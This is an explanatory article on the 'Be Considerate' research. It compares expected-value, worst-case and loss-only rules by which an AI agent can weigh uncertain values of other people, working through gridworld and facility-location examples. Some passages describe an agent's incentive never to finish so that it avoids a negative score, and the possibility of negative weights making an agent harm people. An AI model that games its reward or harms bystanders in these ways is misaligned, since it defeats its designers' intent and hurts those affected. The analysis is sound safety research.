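# Acting for others when their values are uncertain: expected value, worst case or penalised losses

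## What is the problem, and what are the three rules?

Many decisions affect people who have no part in making them. A guardian chooses for a child, and a household robot tidies a room that others will use. The decision-maker may want to do right by those people without knowing what is good for them. One approach is to list the different things they might want, assign each a probability, and combine the list into a single score for every outcome. In 2021, researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, compared three ways of combining the list: take the average, take the worst case, or count only the losses. Similar rules appeared earlier in welfare economics, decision theory and ethics, and most of the arguments for and against the three come from those fields.

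The proposal's example is a kitchen that university students share. In the version in *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), one agent (anything that chooses actions, whether a person or a program) cooks a meal and leaves. Somebody else then comes in and has to work with what the first agent left: an open fridge, a salt shaker on a shelf they may not be able to reach, and traces of peanut on the counter. The first cook is the acting agent, and the task its designer wrote down covers the meal but omits the next person.

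### Vocabulary and the candidate set

A state is a full description of the kitchen at one moment. An action moves the kitchen from one state to another, and the result may be partly random. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward. In the kitchen experiments every action earns −1, so an agent does best by finishing in as few steps as possible. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave and where it earns no more rewards. For the cook, this is the state of the kitchen when the cook walks out.

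Reward judges a single step. A value function judges a whole situation: it gives each state the total reward that someone can expect from then on if they follow a given policy. In symbols,

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, E is the expectation over chance events, and γ (the discount factor, at most 1) sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With γ = 1, a student who needs eight steps to make dinner from state s has V(s) = −8. A shorter student with the same recipe may need ten steps in the same kitchen, because some of the jars are out of easy reach, and for that student V(s) = −10. Value functions can thus differ because people want different things or because they can do different things.

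The acting agent does not know which value function applies, so Alamdari and colleagues give it a candidate set, a finite list 𝒱 of possible value functions, with a probability P(V) for each one. They leave open whose values the functions represent. Each function could belong to a different person, or all of them could be guesses about one person, and a single function may already combine the interests of several people. The calculation is the same whether a probability of 0.25 on the short student's function means that a quarter of the people who use the kitchen are short, or that there is one other user, who has a one-in-four chance of being short.

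What the acting agent tries to maximise is its own reward plus a term for the others, which it receives only on finishing. If r is its own reward for a step and s′ the state the step leads to, then it gets

α₁·r, for every step after which it is still at work;

α₁·r + γ·α₂·F(s′), for the step that ends its work.

F(s′) is the score of the kitchen as the cook leaves it, calculated from the candidate value functions and their probabilities. The weights α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients. With α₂ = 0 the cook is oblivious to everyone else, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward. These weights are separate from the probabilities, since P(V) is how likely a value function is to be the right one, while α₂ is how much the cook cares about the effect on others.

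### Three definitions of the score

Suppose a cook finds the salt on a low shelf near the door (the initial state, s₀) and leaves it on a high shelf above the stove (the final state, s′). The move saves a tall student two steps but adds four for a short student, who has to fetch a stool. These numbers are invented, and γ = 1.

| Candidate | P(V) | V(s₀) | V(s′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next user is tall | 0.75 | −8 | −6 |
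| Next user is short | 0.25 | −10 | −14 |

**The expected-value rule** scores a state by the probability-weighted average of the candidates:

F(s′) = Σ P(V)·V(s′) = 0.75·(−6) + 0.25·(−14) = −8.

The same sum for the kitchen as the cook found it is −8.5. So the move counts as an improvement, because the likely small gain outweighs the unlikely larger loss.

**The worst-case rule** takes the lowest value that any candidate with positive probability assigns:

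F(s′) = min V(s′) over all V with P(V) > 0 = min(−6, −14) = −14.

The initial state scores −10, so the move now clearly makes things worse. Once a candidate is on the list, its probability has no effect. If the chance of a short user fell from 0.25 to 0.001, the score would still be −14, but at zero it would jump to −6. In a June 2021 preprint, also titled *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) wrote that this rule may be desirable for avoiding rare disasters.

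**The loss-only rule** compares each candidate's value with a reference state, here the initial state, and keeps the lower of the two:

F(s′) = Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = 0.75·(−8) + 0.25·(−14) = −9.5.

The tall student's gain has disappeared from the sum, since −6 is better than the −8 they started with and the rule puts −8 in its place. The short student's loss counts in full. It helps to rewrite the formula, using the fact that the lower of two numbers is the second minus whatever the first falls short of it:

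F(s′) = Σ P(V)·V(s₀) − Σ P(V)·max(V(s₀) − V(s′), 0).

The first sum does not depend on what the cook does (it is −8.5 here). The second is the expected loss, 0.25 · 4 = 1. An agent that follows this rule therefore minimises expected loss, and it cannot raise the score above that of the initial state by helping anyone. Alamdari and colleagues introduced the rule for this purpose, because the other two rules reward the agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm, and earlier work on side effects had aimed only at avoiding harm.

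The min applies to each candidate function as a whole, which limits what the rule protects. A value function adds up everything that matters to someone, so if a cook breaks a student's mug but sharpens the student's knives, the student's value function may show no loss. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the best policy under this rule may still do some damage and then just enough good to make up for it. If one candidate function combines several people's values, one person's gain can offset another's loss in the same way.

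The loss-only rule doesn't forbid losses either. Suppose that putting the salt back on the low shelf would take the cook two more steps, and that both caring coefficients are 1. Under the loss-only rule, the cook leaves the salt where it is, because the two extra steps outweigh an expected loss of one point. It would return the salt only if α₂ were above 2. Under the worst-case rule, it returns the salt because doing so gains four points for two steps. Under the expected-value rule, it would leave the salt where it is even if returning it took no extra steps.

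The initial state is the simplest reference, but not the only possible one. *Be Considerate* left the alternatives to later work. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has the same kind of penalty, an average of negative changes over several value functions, but compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step.

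### What the setting assumes

The others act only after the acting agent has finished. They follow fixed policies, so they do not learn, respond or retaliate, and the acting agent cannot control them or offer them anything. Alamdari and colleagues chose this assumption because, they argue, a machine in many real settings cannot compel people to cooperate consistently and rationally, if they care to cooperate at all, and so it should be able to behave considerately without an agreement. The assumption also makes the problem much easier, because the others' fixed behaviour can be treated as part of the environment, which leaves a decision problem for one agent.

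Alamdari and colleagues concede that people seldom take turns so neatly, but suggest that a household robot working while the residents are out comes close. Their preprint also has a variant for agents that act at the same time. In it, the acting agent holds probabilities over the others' reward functions instead of their value functions, and at every step it receives a share of the reward it believes they are getting, without waiting for a final state. The others still follow fixed policies. In the two-stage version, the next user need not start from exactly the state that the cook left, because V(s′) can be an average over the situations that might follow.

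Because the agent receives F only when it finishes, it might do better by never finishing. In the salt example, every score is negative, so an agent that never finishes avoids a negative score. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting (γ = 1), the agent's own reward is negative at every step, and at least one policy is sure to finish. Under these conditions, an endless policy accumulates an infinitely negative reward, while a policy that finishes has a finite total, so every optimal policy finishes. They state the result for the expected-value rule, but the proof requires only that F be finite, so it should also hold for the other two rules. Outside those conditions the problem remains, and they list it as a limitation of the method.

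The candidate set is a larger gap, because the quality of all three scores depends on it. The 2021 preprint assumes that the agent could get its probabilities by watching the environment, by simulation or by asking many people, but offers no method for any of these.

### Where the proposal came from

The formulas grew out of a practical problem with reward functions. A designer who rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room implicitly tells it that a vase in its path is worth nothing. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called this the problem of negative side effects and discussed several possible remedies, including a penalty for changing the environment. They described avoiding side effects as "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities". An externality is an effect of a decision on someone who had no say in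 it, and if everyone likes a side effect there is no reason to avoid it. Ideally, they wrote, a system would understand all the other agents and make sure not to harm their interests, but they thought practical systems that could do this were a long way off. They also raised the idea of an agent that is uncertain about its own reward function, with a prior under which random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

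For the next few years, research mostly followed the other branch and measured side effects by what the acting agent could still do. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the environment from its current state and from a reference state. Their penalty was the average loss of reachability, with improvements counted as zero. This is the expected loss in the rewritten formula above, with the agent's reachability in place of other people's value functions and equal weights in place of probabilities. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) replaced reachability with the agent's ability to score well on a set of auxiliary reward functions, which could be random, and penalised both increases and decreases in that ability.

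The closest precedent is the future-task method of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to complete possible later tasks, averaged over a probability distribution on those tasks. With no discounting, this is the expected-value rule with the agent's own value functions as the candidates. The min in the loss-only rule comes from the same paper. To stop the agent from interfering with events that would have ruled out some tasks anyway, Krakovna and colleagues imagined a second agent that starts from the reference state, and gave the reward for a task only once both agents had reached the goal. If one agent needs n steps and the other n′, the reward comes after the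 larger number of steps. In the deterministic case, its discounted value is therefore the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′, which is the lower of the two agents' values.

An agent can sensibly use its own abilities as a yardstick if it will also do the next job, but they mislead when someone else will. Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen by comparing the expected-value rule with a variant in which the acting agent imagined itself as the next cook. The two methods behaved identically when both cooks had the same abilities. When the next cook had a peanut allergy, the agent that imagined itself as the next cook took one extra step to clean the kitchen, which would have been enough for itself but left the next cook unable to make a meal. The agent using the expected-value rule took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the next cook lost no time. In another case, a tall agent that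 imagined itself as the next cook might put the salt on the top shelf, which added a step for a shorter successor. These runs are good evidence that it matters whose abilities an agent considers, but they don't show how to act under uncertainty, because the acting agent was certain of the next cook's value function.

The 2021 preprint defines the three rules as separate reward functions. The 2022 conference paper combines them into the single formula given above, where the choice of F determines the rule. In November 2024 the same group used the formulas to address how an agent can serve people whose values differ. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot chef in a dormitory kitchen and presents F as a function for aggregating those values. It justifies the candidate set by the diversity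 of goals among the people affected and, in the same sentence, by the agent's uncertainty about what benefits each of them.

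## What do the three rules choose in the same situation?

The cook in the salt example had only two places to leave the salt. When an agent can put an object down anywhere, the three rules can lead it to three different spots. This happened in one of the experiments in *Be Considerate*, and a simpler case on a line shows why.

### Six agents and a doll

Alamdari and colleagues used a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Six agents want to play with the same doll. Each must leave through its own entry point and loses one point for every step. Agent 1, the acting agent, plays with the doll, leaves it somewhere for the next agent and exits. Its caring coefficients are 1 for its own reward and 10 for the others' term. The candidate set contains each agent's value function, calculated assuming that the agent takes the best route, and all the functions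 are equally probable.

Under the expected-value rule, agent 1 did best by putting the doll as close as possible to most of the agents. Under the worst-case rule, it did best by minimising the distance to the furthest agent. Under the loss-only rule, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for agent 6. Alamdari and colleagues also tried two baselines. An agent that imagined itself as the next user left the doll at its own entry point, and an agent that gave no weight to the others took the doll away with it.

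This is an illustration on a single map, and Alamdari and colleagues list it among their qualitative experiments. They show where an optimal policy could leave the doll under each rule, but report no scores for the other five agents. According to the 2021 preprint, they ran each experiment ten times, but rerunning the training on one map doesn't test the rules on other maps. The experiment shows that the rules can disagree, but not how often they do or which of them serves people better.

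### Five people and a tool

The same kind of choice is easy to calculate by hand when everyone stands on a line. Five people stand at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a tool they share lies at 8. Each person's value is minus their distance from the tool, and each has a probability of 0.2. For now, the acting agent loses nothing by carrying the tool. The middle columns of the table give the five people's values.

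| Tool at | Person at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 10 | Expected value | Worst case | Loss-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −8 | **−2.4** | −8 | −6.8 |
| 5 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −5 | −3.8 | **−5** | −6.2 |
| 8 (now) | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −2 | −5.6 | −8 | **−5.6** |

The first two scores can be read off the rows, but the loss-only score has to be calculated. With the tool at 2, the first four people are better off than before, so the rule uses their old values of −8, −7, −6 and −5. The person at 10 used to be two steps from the tool and is now eight steps away, so the rule uses the new value of −8. The five values add up to −34, so the loss-only score, which is their average, is −6.8.

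Position 2 has the highest expected value of any point on the line. It is the median, the position of the middle person. Computer scientists and economists call this kind of problem facility location, and Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2009) give a short proof in *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* that the median always minimises the total distance. A point at distance δ from the median is δ further away from at least half the people, and at most δ nearer to the others. Here, moving the tool from 2 to 3 would take it one step away from three people and bring it one step closer to two. How far away those two are doesn't matter, so if the person at 10 moved to 100, the best position would still be 2.

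That depends on every extra step being equally bad. If value were minus the square of the distance, so that long walks counted for more, the best position would be the mean, 3.2. It also depends on the probabilities. If each step were still equally bad but the person at 10 had a 60 per cent chance of being the next to need the tool, the agent would take it all the way to 10.

Under the worst-case rule, the agent puts the tool at 5, halfway between the two outermost people. The longest walk is then five steps, and moving the tool in either direction would make it longer for one of those two. The three people in between do not affect the choice, and neither do the probabilities, as long as none is zero. Squaring the distances would not change it either. The rule also gives positions 2 and 8 the same score, because the longest walk is eight steps in both cases, although four of the five people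 are much closer to the tool when it is at 2. Alon and colleagues suggest that minimising total distance makes sense for a library, and minimising the longest distance for a fire station.

Under the loss-only rule, the tool stays at 8. Moving it left would take it further from the person at 10, moving it right would take it further from the other four, and the rule gives no credit for bringing it nearer to anyone. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) defines a position as Pareto efficient if no move brings one person nearer without taking someone else further away. Position 8 meets this definition, but so does every other point between 0 and 10, and an agent that found the tool at 4 would leave it there. If the tool were at 12, moving it to 10 would bring everyone two steps nearer without improving the loss-only score.

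On a line, the expected-value rule limits the longest walk better than the worst-case rule limits the average walk. The median is always someone's position, and Alon and colleagues show that a facility at any person's position makes the longest walk at most twice as long as it has to be. In the example, the longest walk is eight steps instead of five. The midpoint has no such limit on the average walk. If 99 people stand at 0 and one stands at 10, the average walk is 0.1 steps with the tool at the median and 5 steps with it at the midpoint.

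The midpoint is also easier to manipulate. People may exaggerate if the agent asks them what they value. If the agent uses the midpoint of their answers, the person at 10 can claim to stand at 20, and the agent will bring the tool to 10. The same lie has no effect on the median. As Alon and colleagues explain, a person can shift the median only by claiming to be on the other side of it, which pushes it further away from them. Lying doesn't help under the loss-only rule either, because the honest answers of the people on the other side are enough to keep the tool at 8. Alon and colleagues also cite a proof that no deterministic method that gives people no reason to lie can guarantee a longest walk of less than twice the minimum, a limit the median already meets.

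In practice, carrying the tool takes effort, so the caring coefficients also affect where the agent leaves it. If each unit of distance takes one step and α₁ = 1, every unit that the tool moves left between 8 and 3 brings it closer to four people and farther from one, which raises the expected value by 0.6. With α₂ = 1, this gain is too small to justify a step, so an agent using the expected-value rule leaves the tool at 8, as it would under the loss-only rule. With α₂ = 2, it carries the tool only to 3, because the last unit would add just 0.2. It carries the tool to 2 only if α₂ is above 5. The coefficient of 10 in the doll experiment would be high enough for the agent to reach the best position under all three rules. At low coefficients, an observer might be unable to tell from the agent's behaviour which rule it was using.

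### The incentive never to finish

The scores in the table are all negative, as in the salt example, so here too the acting agent may gain by never finishing. Suppose that the tool is already in the best position for the expected-value rule, the agent is one step from the exit, the coefficients are again 1 and 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent leaves, it gets

−1 + 0.9 · 10 · (−2.4) = −22.6.

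If it wanders about for ever, it loses one point per step, but because of the discounting this adds up to only

−1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10.

So the agent stays. It would also stay under the other two rules, whose best scores are even lower, at −5 and −5.6. With a step cost of 1 and a negative score F, staying forever is better than leaving at once whenever α₂·|F| is larger than α₁/(1 − γ). If γ were 0.99, α₁/(1 − γ) would be 100, and the agent would leave under any of the rules.

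Without discounting, the total penalty for wandering has no such limit. Proposition 1 of Alamdari and colleagues can therefore guarantee that every optimal policy finishes, provided that each step carries a penalty and some policy is certain to finish. The guarantee also rules out policies that only might go on for ever, because any chance of this from some state makes the expected total reward from that state minus infinity.

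However, the proof needs a little more than a finite final score. One condition missing from Proposition 1 is that α₁ must be positive. The definition of the reward allows α₁ = 0, in which case the agent loses no reward by taking steps. Wandering forever then gives it a total of 0, which is better than any negative score, so in the tool example an agent that cares only about other people would never leave.

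The step costs must also add up to infinity. A negative reward at every step doesn't guarantee this, because costs of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2. Alamdari and colleagues rule this out by assuming finitely many states and actions, so that there is a smallest step cost. The same assumption ensures that any policy that is certain to finish has a finite expected cost. Both points are standard in the theory of shortest-path problems with random outcomes. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) summarises that theory from work by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis in 1991.

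The final score is finite because the candidate value functions are finite by definition, but a realistic value function might not be. Suppose a student needs an ingredient that the kitchen never had, and loses a point for every step spent trying to cook. The student's undiscounted value is then minus infinity, whatever state the acting agent leaves the kitchen in. If that student has any positive probability, all three scores are minus infinity in every final state, and finishing is no better than never finishing. A designer would have to cap the loss or remove the candidate.

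In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues again described the incentive as a complication and cited Proposition 1 as a partial answer, without extending it to discounted rewards. The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues suggests a way to do so. There, the agent receives the score for later tasks at every step before it finishes as well, multiplied by 1 − γ, which Krakovna and colleagues interpret as the probability that the agent will switch to a later task at that point. An agent that stays for ever in a state with score F then collects

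(1 − γ)·F·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = F,

which is exactly what it would get for finishing at once. The rewards for later tasks in their method were never negative, but the sum is the same for a negative F. Staying no longer lets the agent escape a bad score, and as long as its own steps cost it something, it does better to leave.

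## Whose values belong in the set, and how much does each count?

The examples so far began with a fixed list of people. In a real kitchen, the agent's designer has to draw up the list. The students who cook there tonight clearly belong on it. It is less clear whether it should include next year's students, a dog that eats what falls on the floor, or a student who enjoys finding other people's food spoiled.

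Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the legal term "standing" to describe people whose values are included in the process that sets a machine's ethics. He criticises proposals for machines that follow society's combined ethical views. He argues that society has no single combined view, because the result depends on who has standing and how the designer measures and adds up their values. The designer can't leave the choice of members to the process, since it needs members before it can decide anything. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States and other countries, where women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

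The expected-value, worst-case and penalised-loss rules all take the candidate set as given, so someone whose values aren't in it can lose everything without changing any score. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They may prefer to travel fast, while the extra pollution affects people the car doesn't learn from. A designer who ignores public opinion and programs the car to maximise welfare still has to decide whose welfare counts.

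### Everyone the choice might affect

A common answer in democratic theory is the all-affected principle, which gives everyone affected by a decision a right to take part in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very broad version in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) illustrates the argument with a choice between two options, one affecting only A and the other only B. If only the people actually affected may take part, nobody can tell who they are until the decision is made. The principle therefore has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. That means almost everyone, because any dollar or hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else. Goodin accepted, as an ideal, that nearly every person on earth would have a say in nearly every decision.

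Lagerspetz agrees that this is the only coherent reading, but he counts it against the principle. Its supporters wanted a way to draw the boundaries of a democracy, and this reading provides no boundaries. Since a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, some other principle has to determine who votes. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, still held that ideally there would be no limit on who gets a vote.

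An acting agent can include people who could never vote. Lagerspetz says the principle doesn't cover future generations, because they cannot take part in a decision made now. But a value function for a student who will move in next year can go into the candidate set like any other, although someone has to guess what it is. Baum thinks a great deal depends on including future people, who could vastly outnumber those alive today. People tend to value the future less than the present, so a machine that learns only from the living would probably neglect future people.

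Goodin also argued that including too many people does no harm, because voters with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters also act on prejudice, trivial interests and mistakes about their interests. Value functions avoid that problem, since the value function of a person whom no option affects assigns the same value to every final state. But including such people can still change what the agent does.

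Under the expected-value rule, people unaffected by the agent's choice add the same amount to every score, so the ranking of final states doesn't change. However, if all the probabilities must sum to one, including these people also reduces everyone else's weight relative to the agent's own effort. In the example with five people on a line, an agent with α₂ = 2 carries the tool from 8 to 3, because each step adds 1.2 points for the others and subtracts one for the agent's effort. With five more people who never use the tool, each step adds only 0.6, and the agent leaves the tool where it is. The loss-only rule has the same dilution problem.

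The worst-case rule can fail completely if the set includes someone the agent can't help. Suppose a sixth person lives far away and has a value of −20 wherever the tool is. Every position now scores −20, so the rule gives the agent no reason to move the tool for anyone. A designer who wants to combine the worst-case rule with Goodin's broad membership would first have to remove the people the agent can't help.

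### Harmful wishes, animals and the agent itself

Some people's values include harm to others. Lagerspetz mentions "nosy" preferences, such as a religious fundamentalist's distress at the thought that the neighbours may be in a homosexual relationship. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) assume that any reasonable version of the principle needs a moral filter to exclude interests in harming others, but do not argue for this. Baum considers excluding the people who hold such values, as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. He points out that the designer would then have to define who is antisocial, and that ideas of madness and mental illness have changed greatly.

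A filter seems fairer, because a spiteful student also needs to reach the salt. But it is harder to build, since a value function gives one number per state and doesn't show how much of it comes from spite. Without a filter, the loss-only rule is especially vulnerable to spite. If one student is worse off whenever a flatmate eats well, any help for the flatmate counts as a loss, and the rule ignores the flatmate's gain. Under the worst-case rule, the spiteful student decides the outcome whenever their value is the lowest. Under the expected-value rule, the other students' gains can outweigh the spite.

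With animals, the difficulty is finding out what they value. Baum notes that robots already manage livestock on some farms, and that robots which learn only from people could perpetuate the animals' mistreatment, or even worsen it if the managers' callousness replaces the farmhands' empathy. A designer could give the animals standing and study their behaviour or scan their brains, but would have to make sweeping assumptions to turn the results into values.

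The formula includes the acting agent's own reward, multiplied by α₁. In the kitchen example, that reward stands for the task the designer set, so including it doesn't show whether the machine has interests of its own. Baum discusses that question separately. He cites a proposal to grant legal standing to machines that have complex interaction skills, are conscious of themselves and can pursue group benefits. He also cites an opposing view that nobody should build machines that would deserve such standing.

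### Probabilities and caring coefficients

Once people are on the list, the designer has to decide how much each of them counts. With a single list of value functions, a weight of 0.25 might express either doubt or a lower priority. Alamdari and colleagues separate the two by giving each person i a caring coefficient αᵢ and a separate list of possible value functions. The agent's reward for its final step becomes

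α₁·r + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′),

where P(Vᵢⱼ) is the probability that Vᵢⱼ is person i's real value function. Each person's probabilities sum to one, but the coefficients can be any numbers. Adding someone to the list no longer takes weight from the others. The sum over i includes the acting agent, so its own later use of the kitchen can count too.

The score depends only on the product of coefficient and probability, so an observer may not be able to tell the two apart until new information arrives. If a short student walks in, a cook who expected one user of unknown height learns that the next user is short and should move the salt. A cook who already knew that a tall and a short student were both coming, and gave the short one a quarter of the total weight, learns nothing.

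The 2021 preprint also has a version for the worst-off person, in which the agent multiplies each person's expected value by their coefficient and takes the lowest result. This works as intended only when values are negative. If two people have values of −5 and −8, doubling the first person's coefficient turns −5 into −10, so the agent now attends to the first person. If the values are 5 and 8, the same change turns 5 into 10, so the agent attends to the second person instead. A coefficient of zero should remove someone from the calculation, but it would fix the score at zero whenever everyone else's value is positive.

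Political philosophers have a similar debate about how much each affected person's vote should count. Angell and Huseby want the weight of a vote to be proportional to how much the decision affects the voter's interests. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters immensely to one of them and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal and pass if they are proportional. They also pass if we add up the three people's value functions with equal coefficients. For example, a proposal that gives one person 10 points and takes one point from each of the others has a total of +8. Raising the coefficient of the person with the most at stake would count those stakes twice. This assumes that everyone's points are on the same scale, and Alamdari and colleagues warn that they may not be.

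Angell and Huseby reject two other ways to weight votes. Goodin and Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give more weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to. One of Angell and Huseby's objections to this second proposal is that disadvantaged people might use their extra votes to support policies that leave them worse off. In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues suggested a similar weighting, with larger coefficients for people or groups whose expected returns are lower. The objection matters less for an agent that works from value functions, provided the functions are right.

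### What happens when the agent cares more

Alamdari and colleagues tested separate coefficients in a gridworld with a garden. Three agents start at the same point and try to reach an exit, and each loses one point per step. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points if someone walks through it. Agent 1 goes first and gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. If its coefficient for agent 2 is 0, it walks through the garden, and if the coefficient is 1, it walks around. At 10, agent 1 also builds a fence, which loses it 50 points and forces agent 3 to take the longer path.

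The fence is worthwhile only because agent 3 would presumably take the short path through the garden, making agent 2 lose another 20 points. With a coefficient of 10, agent 1 counts that loss as 200 points and is willing to give up 50 to prevent it. The fence becomes worthwhile at a coefficient slightly above 2.5, depending on how many extra steps agent 3 has to take. If all three agents counted equally, the fence would not be worthwhile, because they would lose more than 50 points to save 20. Agent 3 bears part of that loss, although agent 1 cares about agent 3 as much as about itself.

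Another experiment used Craft-World, a gridworld inspired by the game Minecraft. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box in a factory that has only one key. With a coefficient of 0 for the second agent, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make its box. With a small positive coefficient, the first agent returns the key on its way out. As the coefficient rises further, the first agent starts carrying extra materials to the factory for the second, and the agents' average reward falls. According to the 2021 preprint, the first agent loses 12 additional points by leaving extra wood there, and the second agent could have done the work itself for an equal or smaller loss.

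The fall in the average follows from the formula, though Alamdari and colleagues describe it as interesting. With α₁ = 1, the agent gives up c points to save the other agent b points whenever α₂·b is greater than c. At α₂ = 1 it maximises the sum of the two rewards, so no other coefficient can produce a higher total. Above 1, it also accepts trades in which it loses more than the other agent gains.

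Alamdari and colleagues also ran Craft-World with the preprint's variant for agents that act at the same time, without the option of carrying extra materials. They found three patterns of behaviour:

| Coefficient for the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
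| Between 0.011 and 1 | Makes its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. By returning the key, the first agent loses one point and spares the second a loss of 90, so it is worth doing at any coefficient above 1/90, or about 0.011. By letting the second agent go first, the first agent loses eight points and spares the second a loss of eight, so it is worth doing only at coefficients above 1. The total doesn't fall at high coefficients here, because the two agents swap places. Almost any concern for the second agent is enough to prevent the large loss in this example, but only because the first agent gives up so little to prevent it.

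### Copying and merging entries

A designer can also change how much someone counts by listing them more than once. Suppose the designer starts with the five people at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, adds five copies of the person at 10, and gives all ten entries equal probability. Under the expected-value rule, the best place for the tool moves from 2 to 10, where the score is −3.4 compared with −5.2 at 2. Four copies would have been enough to move it there. Under the worst-case rule, the best place is still 5, because the outermost people are still at 0 and 10. Under the loss-only rule, the tool stays at 8.

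The copies don't change the loss-only rule's choice here, but only because leaving the tool alone hurts nobody. Suppose something blocks position 8 and the agent has to choose between 7 and 9. With the original five people, it chooses 7, because 7 makes things worse for one person and 9 for four. With the copies, it chooses 9, because 7 now makes things worse for six entries and 9 still for only four.

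The worst-case rule is unaffected by copies but very sensitive to a single new extreme. If one person at 30 joins the original five, the best position under this rule moves from 5 to 15. Under the expected-value rule, the best position hardly changes, since any point between 2 and 3 is now equally good. The loss-only rule still leaves the tool at 8.

If six people really live at 10, the expected-value rule is right to count them all, but it goes wrong when one person gets six entries. Baum describes a similar problem with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it. A vocal minority wrote repeatedly, and Tay learned to repeat their obscenities. The problem would be harder to resolve if software had standing, because anyone could copy it in large numbers. If every copy counted equally, the copies could outweigh everyone else, but Baum thinks it would arguably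 be unjust to exclude them just because they are numerous. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he considers people who might deliberately change who makes up society, for example through fertility policy or genocide.

Merging entries causes a different problem. Suppose A and B both start at 0, and an action takes 5 points from A and gives B 100. The designer can give each of them an entry with probability one half, or add their values in one function with probability 1.

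| Rule | Score with separate entries | Score with one summed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 47.5 | 95 |
| Worst case | −5 | 95 |
| Loss-only | −2.5 | 0 |

Doing nothing scores 0 in every case. The expected-value rule favours the action whether the entries are separate or merged, and merging only doubles the score. The worst-case rule rejects the action when the entries are separate and favours it when they are merged. The loss-only rule rejects it when they are separate and ranks it equal to doing nothing when they are merged, because B's gain outweighs A's loss, leaving no net loss to count.

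Baum suggests that leaving out children may not matter much as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. But if a family has a single value function, a large enough gain for the parents can outweigh the child's loss, so the worst-case and loss-only rules don't protect the child individually. Both rules need a separate entry for each person they are meant to protect.

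### Counting the tasks that others can still start

Alamdari and colleagues have another version of the reward, which measures what other people will still be able to do. It uses options, a term in reinforcement learning for a skill that consists of a policy, a condition for stopping and a set of states in which the skill can begin. Only the last of these, the initiation set I, matters here. The score of a final state is

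F(s′) = Σ P(I)·1[s′ ∈ I],

where P(I) is the probability that someone will next attempt the task with initiation set I, and the bracket equals 1 if they can start it from s′ and 0 if they can't. F is therefore the probability that the next person will be able to start their task.

In their experiment, the acting agent collects a package from a locked mail room and then has to leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents are equally likely to need it. Two of them can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area. With a coefficient of 1, the acting agent leaves the key in Room 1, the nearest place. With a coefficient of 5 it chooses Room 2, and with a coefficient of 25 it chooses the common area.

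These choices also show roughly how far apart the places are. At a coefficient of 5, serving another 40 per cent is worth two points, so Room 2 can be at most two steps further than Room 1. The last agent adds 20 per cent, which is worth one point at a coefficient of 5 and five points at 25. A worst-case version of the score would give both rooms 0 and the common area 1, because one agent can't enter either room.

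Under this version, nobody counts for more just because their rewards are larger numbers. But an essential task counts no more than a trivial one with the same probability. If all the listed tasks are equally probable, splitting one into two gives it more influence, much as copying a person does. Some tasks are harmful, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest that an agent could give a negative weight to a deer's option of eating the vegetables and build a fence to keep the deer out. They acknowledge that someone could also use negative weights to make an agent harm people.

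To distinguish important tasks from trivial ones, they propose multiplying each bracket by the task's value. This fails if values are negative, as they are in the kitchen. A student who can start cooking and needs eight steps contributes −8 to the score, while a student who can't start contributes 0, so the agent does better by locking the kitchen. To avoid this, a designer would have to measure each task's value relative to what the person has if they can't do it, so that being able to start a worthwhile task always adds to the score.

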